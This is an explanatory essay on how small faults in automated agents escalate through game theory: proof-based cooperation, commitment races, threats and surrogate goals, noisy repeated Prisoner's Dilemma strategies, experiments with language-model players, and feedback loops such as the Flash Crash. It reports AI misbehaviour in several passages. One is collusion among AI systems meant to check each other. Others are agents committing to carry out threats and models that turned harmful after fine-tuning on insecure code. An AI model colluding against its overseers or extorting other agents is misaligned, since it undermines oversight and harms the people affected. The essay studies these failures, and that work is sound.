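The basic proof-seeking program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Its behavior against a copy of itself is not obvious, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. The answer comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, which guarantees that a formal system can prove P if it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".

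Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If P has a proof, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this implication from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The program therefore finds the proof, and both copies cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the derivation in this form.

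The same reasoning can also lead programs to defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also considers a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Let P be the statement that this program defects against its copy. If P has a proof, the program will find it and defect, so P is true. Löb's theorem again implies that P has a proof, so the two programs defect against each other, even though they look more generous than the originals. A programmer could make this change with good intentions and would have to know some logic to see the problem.

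All of this assumes that the programs search long enough. A real program has to stop at some point, and if it hasn't found a proof by then, it falls back on a default. Critch and colleagues give the generous program a limit of ten characters and match it against one that always defects. No proof fits into ten characters, so the generous program cooperates and gets exploited. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. A limit that is too short makes the stricter program defect against a willing partner instead. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem that two copies cooperate when the limit is large enough. Leaving a few zeros off the limit by mistake could make it too small for them to cooperate.

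Most current agents run on neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large network's output may be impossible. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the less the programs could observe, the less cooperation they sustained. Less cooperation can be desirable, since Duclaux and colleagues worry about collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. But a company that hides its agents' workings to prevent collusion may also lose useful cooperation.

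Language-model agents can already play such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote their strategies as Python code and adapted them to their opponents' code. The best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about these programs, so they could still misread some of them. An agent could also read its opponent's code correctly and still be wrong about what the opponent will do. Clifton imagines two robots that make their moves by pressing buttons, and a robot might not press the button its program chose.

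### Incompatible commitments

When agents cannot read each other's code, they may try to commit themselves to an action instead. Players in the game of Chicken benefit from committing, so each has a reason to commit first. Clifton calls this a commitment race, a term he takes from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and gives the example of AI systems that hurry to commit to carrying out threats if others refuse their demands.

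The hurry makes small delays dangerous. Suppose each maintenance agent, on the morning after the lockout, can commit to waiting until the other restores access. Before committing, each checks whether the other has announced that it has already done so. Announcements normally arrive in a tenth of a second, but today they are two seconds late. The billing agent sees no announcement and commits. One second later the bookings agent sees none either and commits too. Both have followed a sensible rule, but both services go down and each agent loses 10. Checking again after a few seconds would have avoided this, but an agent that waits may find that the other has already committed, and then it must give way and lose 1.

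It is unclear whether more openness helps. Clifton notes that close monitoring can reveal a dangerous commitment before it is complete, but also that a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to commit by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it.

He also sketches a safer way to commit. An agent can threaten harm unless the other side accepts a particular split of the prize, instead of demanding all of it. If both agents play Chicken at random in equilibrium, each expects a payoff of −0.1, so any split of a prize worth 1 is better for both. Coordinating is difficult because many splits would work and the agents have to choose the same one separately.

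One way to choose is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no deal. When the agents can divide the prize freely, this makes their gains equal. If each agent would lose 10 in a crash, both should demand half. Suppose the billing agent instead estimates that the bookings agent would lose 10.2. It then demands 0.6, because 10 + 0.6 equals 10.2 + 0.4. The bookings agent, which estimates both losses at 10, still demands 0.5. The demands add up to 1.1, neither agent can back down, and each loses about 10 because of a 2 per cent difference in one estimate.

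The agents can also clash when their estimates agree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard rule, sets each side's gain in proportion to the most it could gain. With the billing agent's figures, it splits the prize almost exactly in half. If the billing agent uses the Nash rule and the bookings agent uses this one, their demands again add up to about 1.1.

Higher stakes make such an arrangement more fragile. Under the Nash rule, an error in the estimated cost of the crash shifts the demand by half the error, however small the prize is. If the crash cost 100 instead of 10, a 0.2 per cent difference between the agents' estimates would be enough to cause it. An error in the other direction would do no harm, because the demands would add up to less than 1. Clifton calls the single take-it-or-leave-it proposal brittle and suggests committing to a procedure instead, such as alternating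 offers. The agents could then discover that their figures differ before either carries out a threat.

### Threats, bluffs and surrogate goals

In Clifton's threat game, a threatener demands something and a target can give in or refuse. The table lists the target's payoff first, and its middle column covers a proposed remedy called a surrogate goal.

| | Threat against what the target values | Threat against the surrogate goal | No threat |
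|---|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Once a target has refused a threat, carrying it out lowers the threatener's payoff by 2 and gains it nothing. The target can therefore conclude that a rational threatener is bluffing, unless the threatener has committed in advance to carrying out the threat. A target that misses the message announcing this commitment will mistake the threat for a bluff and refuse. The target then gets −10 and the threatener gets −2. If the target had given in, it would have got −5 and the threatener 5.

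A small error in estimating the chance of a bluff can change the target's decision. The target loses 5 if it gives in. If it refuses, it loses 10 when the threat is real and nothing when it is a bluff, so it should refuse if it thinks the chance of a bluff is above one half. If the evidence supports 45 per cent but a small error raises the estimate to 55, the target refuses when it should give in. The threatener can make a similar mistake, because a threat looks worthwhile to it whenever it thinks the chance of the target giving in is above two in seven.

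A policy of refusing every threat is not itself a fault. If the threatener knows about the policy, its best response is not to threaten, and both sides get 0. The damage comes when one agent is wrong about what the other will do.

Surrogate goals, which Clifton takes from proposals by Baumann, are meant to make such mismatches harmless. The target adopts an extra goal that does not really matter to it, and responds to threats against that goal as it would to threats against things it values. For example, a company might program its agent to protect a meaningless file as carefully as its customers' records. If the file is slightly easier to threaten than the records, a rational extortionist will threaten the file. If something then goes wrong and the threat is carried out, the target loses nothing, as the middle column shows.

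The protection depends on a margin of 0.1, the difference between −1.9 and −2. If the engineers misjudge these values and the file is slightly harder to threaten than the records, the extortionist returns to the records. The same happens if the target gives in slightly less often to threats against the file. Suppose the target gives in to 80 per cent of threats against its records. A threat against them is then worth 3.6 to the extortionist on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2). If the target gives in at the same rate when the file is threatened, a threat against the file is worth 3.62, and the extortionist prefers it. If the rate for the file is 79 per cent, the threat is worth only 3.55, and the extortionist threatens the records instead.

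Learned agents would find it hard to keep within such a margin. Clifton notes that advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify, so they would have to show through their actions that they care about the surrogate goal. He also says an agent might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third, giving up more resources each time. The proposal is still theoretical, and the numbers in the table are illustrative. A wider margin would let the scheme tolerate larger errors, but a goal that is much easier to threaten would also attract more threats.

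### Faults in training

A learned policy gets its decision logic from training, and people write the code and assemble the data for that training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early example of a small training fault. Researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to continue stories in ways that people preferred, such as with a positive tone. The reward came from human ratings, and a penalty kept the model close to natural language. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

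The paper explains that a reversed reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model wrote fluent English while being optimized for the lowest ratings. The instructions told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when a story opened innocently. Each low rating reinforced the behaviour it was meant to discourage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters something like the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota assembly line.

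The incident shows that a tiny written error can reverse a system's aim without reducing its skill. It is weak evidence that such errors survive testing, since anyone who read a page of output would have noticed the problem. It also involved a single story-writing model with no other agent to act against.

A defect in training data can be harder to notice. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took language models that developers had already trained to behave well and trained them further on examples of code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises and builds on this experiment.

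Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the vulnerabilities, not just on the vulnerabilities themselves. In principle, a data-cleaning script that deleted the educational framing could make a harmless training set harmful without changing any of the code in it.

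A team that tested a coding agent only on coding might find the vulnerabilities in its code but miss the change in its other behavior. If many agents ran on the same model, they would all share the defect. However, giving harmful answers to questions is not the same as attacking other agents, and the experiment did not put the models in conflict with anyone.

### Are most faults merely incapacitating?

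One could object that a serious defect in an agent's decision logic is more likely to make it produce nonsense than fight effectively, because random damage to a complicated machine usually stops it from working. OpenAI's bug partly supports this. It reversed two signs and produced a model that was both fluent and offensive, but reversing only one would probably have produced gibberish.

But testing changes the mix of faults that remain. In an invented example, 990 of 1,000 faults cripple an agent and the other 10 leave it capable but misdirect it. If tests catch 99 per cent of the crippling faults and half of the misdirecting ones, about 10 crippling and 5 misdirecting faults survive. Misdirecting faults rise from 1 per cent of the total to about a third. A shift in this direction is plausible in practice because a crippled agent usually fails its first test, while a misdirected one may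 pass.

An agent also does not have to be good at fighting to do harm, contrary to the objection's assumption. The program with the extra comment, the one with the one-second limit and the strict proof-seeking program with too short a search had no special skill at fighting. Each defected by default because it failed to recognise a partner. Engineers often have good reasons for choosing such defaults, as with the maintenance agents' security rule, because an agent that trusts whatever it cannot verify is easy to exploit. But where the cautious default is to lock others out or carry out a threat, an agent can start a conflict just by misjudging another agent.

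The objection is more convincing about the size of the harm. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent loses 2 points because of the comment line, and then the game ends. Agents can lose much more in Chicken and the threat game, but only because they already have the means to do that much damage. A small fault can do more harm than a single encounter allows only if other agents respond to it, and others respond to those responses.

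## How one mistake turns into repeated retaliation

Game theorists study chains of responses with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds and remember the earlier ones. Even a selfish player may benefit from cooperating, because defecting in one round can provoke the other player to retaliate later. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous for its success in Axelrod's computer tournaments.

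As Axelrod admits in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, those tournaments did not really deal with players who make the wrong move by accident or misread the other player's move. Game theorists call such random mistakes noise, and tit-for-tat performs badly when they occur.

Suppose each of the two maintenance agents decides every night whether to leave the other's access open or lock the other out. The payoffs are the same as before, and both agents play tit-for-tat. On the second night, the billing agent locks the other out by mistake.

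| Night | Billing agent | Bookings agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaves open | leaves open | 3, 3 |
| 2 | locks (by mistake) | leaves open | 5, 0 |
| 3 | leaves open | locks | 0, 5 |
| 4 | locks | leaves open | 5, 0 |
| 5 | leaves open | locks | 0, 5 |

After the second night both agents follow their rule perfectly, and they take turns locking each other out until another mistake happens. Each now averages 2.5 points a night instead of 3. Every lockout leads to exactly one more, so the loop gain is 1 and the disturbance neither grows nor dies out.

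A second mistake can end the feud or make it worse. If the agent whose turn it is to lock accidentally leaves access open, cooperation resumes. If the other agent accidentally locks, both keep locking from then on, each scoring 1 point a night.

### Why the average falls to 2.25

Over a long game, the four possible outcomes become equally frequent. Suppose each move has probability ε of coming out wrong. Any given outcome can then follow any of the four outcomes of the previous night. It follows one of them if neither agent slips, which has probability (1 − ε)². It follows each of two others if one particular agent slips and the other does not, which has probability ε(1 − ε). It follows the last only if both slip, which has probability ε². These four probabilities add up to 1, so if each outcome has a frequency of one quarter on one night, each has a frequency of one quarter on the next.

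Mistakes also let the game move from any outcome to any other, so it settles into this pattern wherever it starts. The average payoff is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) give the general result in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*.

The error rate affects how long the decline takes, but not the expected payoff the agents eventually reach. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, the expected payoff falls halfway from 3 towards 2.25 in about 43 rounds. At 0.1 per cent, it takes about ten times as long. A developer who tested the two agents together for 20 rounds at the 1 per cent rate would see no mistakes in two tests out of three.

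### Three repairs and what they cost

Generous tit-for-tat lets some defections go unpunished. If it forgives one in three, each defection provokes an average of two-thirds of another, so the loop gain is below 1. One mistake then leads to 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 defections, including the mistake itself. Each defection lowers the pair's combined score by one point, because they score 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3. At a 1 per cent error rate, the two players together make 0.02 mistakes and lose 0.06 points a round, so each averages about 2.97 points.

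With these payoffs, one in three is the highest forgiveness rate that doesn't reward defection. A player that defects once against a cooperating partner gains 2 points in that round. If the partner retaliates, the player gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. With a two-thirds chance of retaliation, the expected loss is also 2, so the defection gains nothing. At a forgiveness rate of one half, the expected loss would be only 1.5, and occasional defection would raise the player's score. Setting the rate too low also reduces scores. If an engineer typed 0.033 instead of 0.33 for both agents, their average would drop to about 2.77.

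Generosity seems to help people too. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise made people cooperate less with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat, and that a slightly more generous partner overcame this effect.

An agent playing contrite tit-for-tat accepts punishment it has earned. If the billing agent locks by mistake, the bookings agent retaliates the next night, but the billing agent leaves access open and does not retaliate in turn. Both cooperate from then on. The pair loses only 2 points from the mistake, and a player that always defects gains nothing extra.

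Win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov) does not depend on who was at fault. An agent using it repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1. After a mistaken lockout, the billing agent has scored 5, so it locks again, and the bookings agent has scored 0, so it switches to locking. Both then score 1, so both switch back to leaving access open. In all, the pair scores 5 points less than it would have without the mistake. The rule is easy to exploit because it cooperates every second round against a player that always defects.

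All of these calculations concern mistakes in acting, where an agent means to do one thing and does another. Contrition does not fix mistakes in perceiving. Suppose both agents play contrite tit-for-tat, and the billing agent wrongly records on the second night that the bookings agent locked it out. On the third night it locks the bookings agent out in return. The bookings agent did nothing to provoke this, so it retaliates on the fourth. The billing agent considered the matter settled, so it takes the retaliation for a new attack. Each agent has recorded the other as the first to attack, so contrition gives neither a reason to stop retaliating.

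Generosity still works here, because a player can forgive a defection without knowing who was to blame. Boerlijst and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift also recovers quickly. The table compares the rules when both players use the same one.

| Rule | Points the pair loses per mistaken action | Recovers from a misperception? | What a constant defector averages against it |
|---|---|---|---|
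| Tit-for-tat | 1 a round until the next mistake | No | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 1 in 3) | 3 on average | Yes | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | No | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | Yes | 3 |

The maintenance agents' mistyped timeout causes a mistake in perception, and the billing agent's own records contain no sign that its restarts are a mistake. Making the agents contrite would therefore address a different problem.

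Timing also affects whether players recover from a mistake. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies players who move in turn instead of simultaneously. According to the paper, if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they copy each other's defections until another mistake occurs. Win-stay, lose-shift also fails to recover in this version. Agents that check on each other at staggered times are closer to this game than to the simultaneous one, so a repair that worked in simultaneous tests might fail once the checks are staggered.

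Boerlijst and colleagues describe another strategy, Prudent Pavlov, that withstands both kinds of mistake and resists invading strategies. Feuds are therefore not inevitable in game theory. But the strategy works best when both players use it, and agents from different developers may not.

### How the repairs fare against strangers

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, measured how well each repaired rule scored against the 63 rules from Axelrod's second tournament. The entrants had not designed those rules for noise. Every move had a 1 per cent chance of being switched to its opposite, and games averaged 151 moves.

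Generous tit-for-tat, which here forgave 10 per cent of defections, scored higher than all 63 original rules. Contrite tit-for-tat beat all but five of them. Win-stay, lose-shift ranked below 55 of them, and adding generosity to it helped only a little. The pattern held at error rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent, although contrition did slightly better than generosity at rates above 1 per cent.

In a second test, Wu and Axelrod let successful rules spread. All 67 rules started with equal shares of a simulated population, and each rule's share in the next generation depended on its score in the current one. Contrite tit-for-tat had the largest share by generation 1,000 and 97 per cent of the population by generation 2,000. Generous tit-for-tat did well early and then declined. Win-stay, lose-shift had fallen below one part in a million by generation 100.

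The two tests disagree because contrition corrects only a player's own mistakes. If an ordinary tit-for-tat player defects by accident, a contrite partner retaliates and the feud begins. This stops being a problem once most players correct their own mistakes. A company that deploys an agent among unfamiliar ones should therefore probably prefer generosity, at least at first. However, the only noise in both tests was mistakes in acting, which favours contrition. Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite tit-for-tat cannot persist when players can also misperceive moves.

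### Spirals and deterrence

On 1 September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States and the Soviet Union then responded angrily to each other, and tensions rose sharply for a short time. Wu and Axelrod use the incident as an example of noise between states.

International relations scholars describe this more broadly as the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. One state arms to protect itself. A second state cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms too, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, developed this into the spiral model. Each government knows that its own intentions are peaceful and assumes that others know it too. It therefore sees no innocent reason for the other side's military build-up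 and concludes that the other side is hostile. Its response leads the other side to the same conclusion.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players have only two moves, so retaliation can continue forever but cannot become more severe. This is why tit-for-tat players lose less than a point a round. The spiral model also covers escalation, such as a state answering a patrol with a blockade. Software agents can escalate too if their permissions allow it, as the maintenance agents did when they went from restarting each other to revoking access.

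Deterrence theorists give the opposite advice. They argue that an aggressor attacks when it expects weakness, and that a conciliatory gesture teaches it to demand more. Jervis compared the two models because the firmness that one recommends makes a spiral worse, and the concessions that the other recommends encourage an aggressor.

Axelrod ran a demonstration at a US–Soviet conference in 1988 that supports the deterrence view. He had Catherine Kelleher, an American security expert, play a noisy Prisoner's Dilemma against Sergei Blagovolin, a Soviet nuclear strategist. Each move had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong, and neither player could tell whether the other's moves were intended. Kelleher defected in six of the nine rounds. Blagovolin thought most of these defections were accidents, because he expected Americans, and women in particular, to be cooperative. Kelleher had guessed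 that he would think so and defected deliberately. She won by 25 points to 15. Axelrod calculates that if both had played contrite tit-for-tat, Kelleher would have earned 27 points and Blagovolin 22, so even she would have scored higher.

Whether an agent should forgive a defection depends on how likely it is to be a mistake. Suppose that one partner in 100 always tries to defect, the rest play tit-for-tat, and 1 per cent of all moves are mistakes. If a new partner defects in the first round, it is equally likely to be hostile or to have made a mistake (0.01 × 0.99 each). If the agent has cooperated throughout and the partner defects again in the second round, the odds that it is hostile are 99 to 1. An agent that waits for this second defection before retaliating loses one point if the partner is hostile, but avoids starting a feud if the partner is friendly.

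Some strategies delay retaliation. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) mentions tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. But a partner that knows the rule can defect every second round and average 4 points. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) analyses a more flexible strategy, in which each player continually runs a statistical test on the other's moves and retaliates once there is enough evidence of cheating. Players can sustain cooperation this way if they are patient enough. However, the punishment is permanent, so a false alarm would do lasting harm, and a test strict enough to make false alarms rare takes longer to detect real cheating.

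Waiting is also risky when the first strike could be decisive. The security dilemma is most severe when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Both conditions hold for the maintenance agents. Whichever agent locks the other out first cannot be locked out itself, and a restart looks the same whether it is a repair or an attack. Their designers could change both conditions by creating a repair command that cannot affect access and by letting a locked-out agent restore its own access. Each agent could then hold off on retaliating with less risk of being permanently locked out.

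### Do language models forgive?

A language-model agent has no written forgiveness rate, so researchers have to play against it to find out how readily it forgives. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a player that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again, even when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect only once. But when they told it that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again in round 3.

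A player that never forgives does far worse than tit-for-tat when there is noise. At a 1 per cent error rate, two such players cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before the first mistake, then score about 1 point a round for the rest of the game. In this experiment, one sentence in the prompt was enough to change the behaviour, so a developer who forgot it could leave an agent unforgiving without noticing.

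GPT-4 is now an old model, and other models may not behave the same way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers and generations play competitive games in increasingly similar ways but differ in how they cooperate. In some games, the models played against 13 scripted strategies, ranging from constant cooperation to permanent defection after the other player defects once. Every model faced the same scripts, so the opponent cannot explain differences in how the models played these games.

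Some agents behave more like tit-for-tat players. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) had an agent choose a quantity each round, in a game where 3.75 each is best for the pair and 5 each is the result when both act in their own interest. In round 6, the experimenters made its opponent jump to 5.625, the most profitable response to a partner at 3.75. The agent retaliated with 5. In the next round the opponent dropped to 2.5, and the agent immediately returned to 3.75. This is encouraging, but the opponent had given up profit to make amends, and an opponent that does not know it has done anything wrong would have no reason to do that.

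A scripted betrayal also happens only once, whereas noise keeps producing new ones. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, turned these into Python programs, and had the programs play matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, noise gave each move a 10 per cent chance of being the opposite of what the program chose. At that rate, the average score of two tit-for-tat players would fall halfway to 2.25 in about four rounds. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that GPT-4o favoured aggressive agents more than Claude did, while the two models performed similarly with cooperative and neutral strategies. When strategies are written as code, an engineer can insert one false defection and check whether cooperation returns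 before any agent uses the program.

The wording of a task can matter as much as the choice of model. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reanalysed published results for three models in four games and estimated that cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher when a game was described as sharing between friends than when it was described as business, with the same payoffs. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper used reconstructed figures. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit numerical payoffs to realistic stories. Across 14 models, this made selfish equilibrium choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken 7.7 percentage points more common, and choices that were best for everyone 10.6 points less common. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models that did well in English often did badly in Vietnamese, and vice versa.

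These changes in wording wouldn't look like faults to the people who made them, but two agents on the same model could treat the same slip differently because one team wrote "client" and the other wrote "partner".

Noise can also come from the software around a model. In the repeated games of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a program reads each model's answer and enters its move. If the program cannot find a valid move after one retry, it enters a defection. This is a reasonable way to avoid discarding games, but the other player then sees a formatting error as a defection. In a deployed system, a developer could instead have the program report that no valid move arrived, so the other agent would have no defection to retaliate against.

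## Feedback loops between automated systems

In some feedback loops, a disturbance grows on every round, whereas a feud between two tit-for-tat players does not grow by itself. The second premise of the argument, that interaction amplifies some faults, depends largely on these growing loops. Some well-known commercial failures show how they arise. The systems involved were much simpler than language-model agents and mostly followed fixed rules, so people could work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

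### Two sellers and one book

In April 2011, a researcher in evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) reports that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. The Register (2011) quotes the pricing rules that Eisen worked out for the new copies by checking the listings every day. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

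Each rule made sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports Eisen's guess that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a markup because it would have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order. Either rule would have produced a stable price against a rival with a fixed price. The fault was that neither rule had an upper limit.

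The loop gain, or growth per trip round the loop, is the product of the two multipliers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

If bordeebook's price goes up by $1, profnath's goes up by just under $1 the next day, and bordeebook's then goes up by about $1.27. At this rate, prices double roughly every three days. Ten rounds multiply them by 10.8, which takes $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million. Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the price on 18 April as $23,698,655.93, which matches this calculation.

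Starting from a price of $135, the same loop would take 51 days to reach that peak. After the first week the book would cost about $700, which anyone who checked might take for the price of an expensive textbook.

To damp the loop, the sellers would have had to bring its gain, the product of their two price multipliers, below 1. If bordeebook kept its multiplier, profnath's would have had to be below 0.787, a discount of more than 21 per cent. If profnath kept its own, bordeebook's would have had to be below 1.0017, which leaves almost no markup. A moderate change would only have slowed the growth. If bordeebook had used a multiplier of 1.10, the gain would still have been 1.098 and prices would have doubled about once a week.

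With these rules, a gain below 1 would make both prices fall towards zero, because neither rule refers to what the book is worth. If profnath multiplied by 0.75, for example, the gain would be 0.953 and both prices would fall by about 5 per cent a day. A better repair would tie one price to something outside the loop. If bordeebook charged the average of $100 and the price its old rule gives, the gain would be 0.634 and its price would settle at about $137. If something then pushed that price $10 too high, the excess would shrink to $6.34 after one day and $4.02 after two.

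Somebody eventually noticed the prices. AskWoody reports that profnath's price dropped to $106.23 on 19 April and bordeebook's then dropped to $134.97. That is 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was still running. A week later the only new copy on sale cost $976.98, and AskWoody suspected another loop. The sellers probably lost no more than a few sales, since buyers could get a used copy for $35.54.

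### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and securities.

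Markets were already nervous about Greek debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Regulators did not name the company, but it was Waddell & Reed. Its algorithm aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

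High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and hold little for long, probably bought the first contracts. They soon began selling them, largely to each other. In 14 seconds shortly before the crash ended, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The selling algorithm set its pace by trading volume, so this activity made it sell faster even as real buyers were disappearing.

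In a simple model of this loop, each contract the algorithm sells leads to *k* contracts of trading over the next minute, and the algorithm responds by selling another 0.09 × *k*. The gain, 0.09 × *k*, is above 1 if *k* is more than about 11. Even at a gain of 0.5, the algorithm sells twice as fast as it would in response to everyone else's trading alone.

The fall then spread to individual shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reprints a summary of the official findings, explains that many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far. Some firms then withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder offers to buy that nobody had expected to use, some as low as a penny. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 in about four minutes.

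The regulators also described an earlier sale by the same company that was at least as large. That time the company combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May. The comparison supports the view that the choice of algorithm was at fault, though the market was also in a worse state on 6 May.

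Several market participants told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the sale had not caused the crash. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the seller pointed out that the E-mini had rallied during its trade. The official figures partly support this. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the low point and the remaining 40,000 in the next six minutes, while prices were rising rapidly. Its selling could therefore push the market down only when buyers were scarce.

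The CFTC (2015) later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means misleading others with orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order to the millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, because his orders were far from the current price, where imbalances had little or no relation to later price changes. They found that the official explanation fitted the data.

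How well the crash supports the argument about small faults depends on what triggered it. A $4.1 billion sale is a large disturbance, even if one setting made it dangerous. If Sarao's much smaller operation had been enough, the crash would be stronger evidence that markets can magnify a small disturbance.

Other research locates the weakness in the market itself. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' trades and prices was the same during the crash as on the previous three days. Together with slower intermediaries, these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that the crash became possible when traders stopped linking prices in one market to prices in another. If either account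 is right, the feedback loop did not require any high-frequency trader's program to be defective.

The E-mini stopped falling at 2:45:28, when a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. The exchange designed this safeguard for chains of automatic sell orders that would move the price by more than six index points, a little over half a per cent at the time, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades were made. Trading then restarted with an auction, and prices steadied.

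According to the official account, the pause gave buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that reports of trades in a fund that tracks the same index had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Shortly after the pause, once the delay had reached 90 seconds, the reports started to be labelled as late. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were out of date. The pause may itself have allowed the labelling to catch up.

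Afterwards the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Trades closer to that level, including sales at half the 2:40 price, were not cancelled.

### A race inside Amazon's cloud

Automated systems can also interfere with each other through timing. In a race condition, the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first. A race condition brought down much of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the failure in detail.

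Programs reach DynamoDB, an AWS database service, by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put them into effect. The three copies work independently, so that the service can keep going if one fails. Before an Enactor starts to apply a list, it checks once that the list is newer than the one in use. That night the following happened:

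1. One Enactor made its check and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer lists, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes lists much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the slow Enactor applied its old list to DynamoDB's main address, overwriting the newer one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old list, which was now the one in use.

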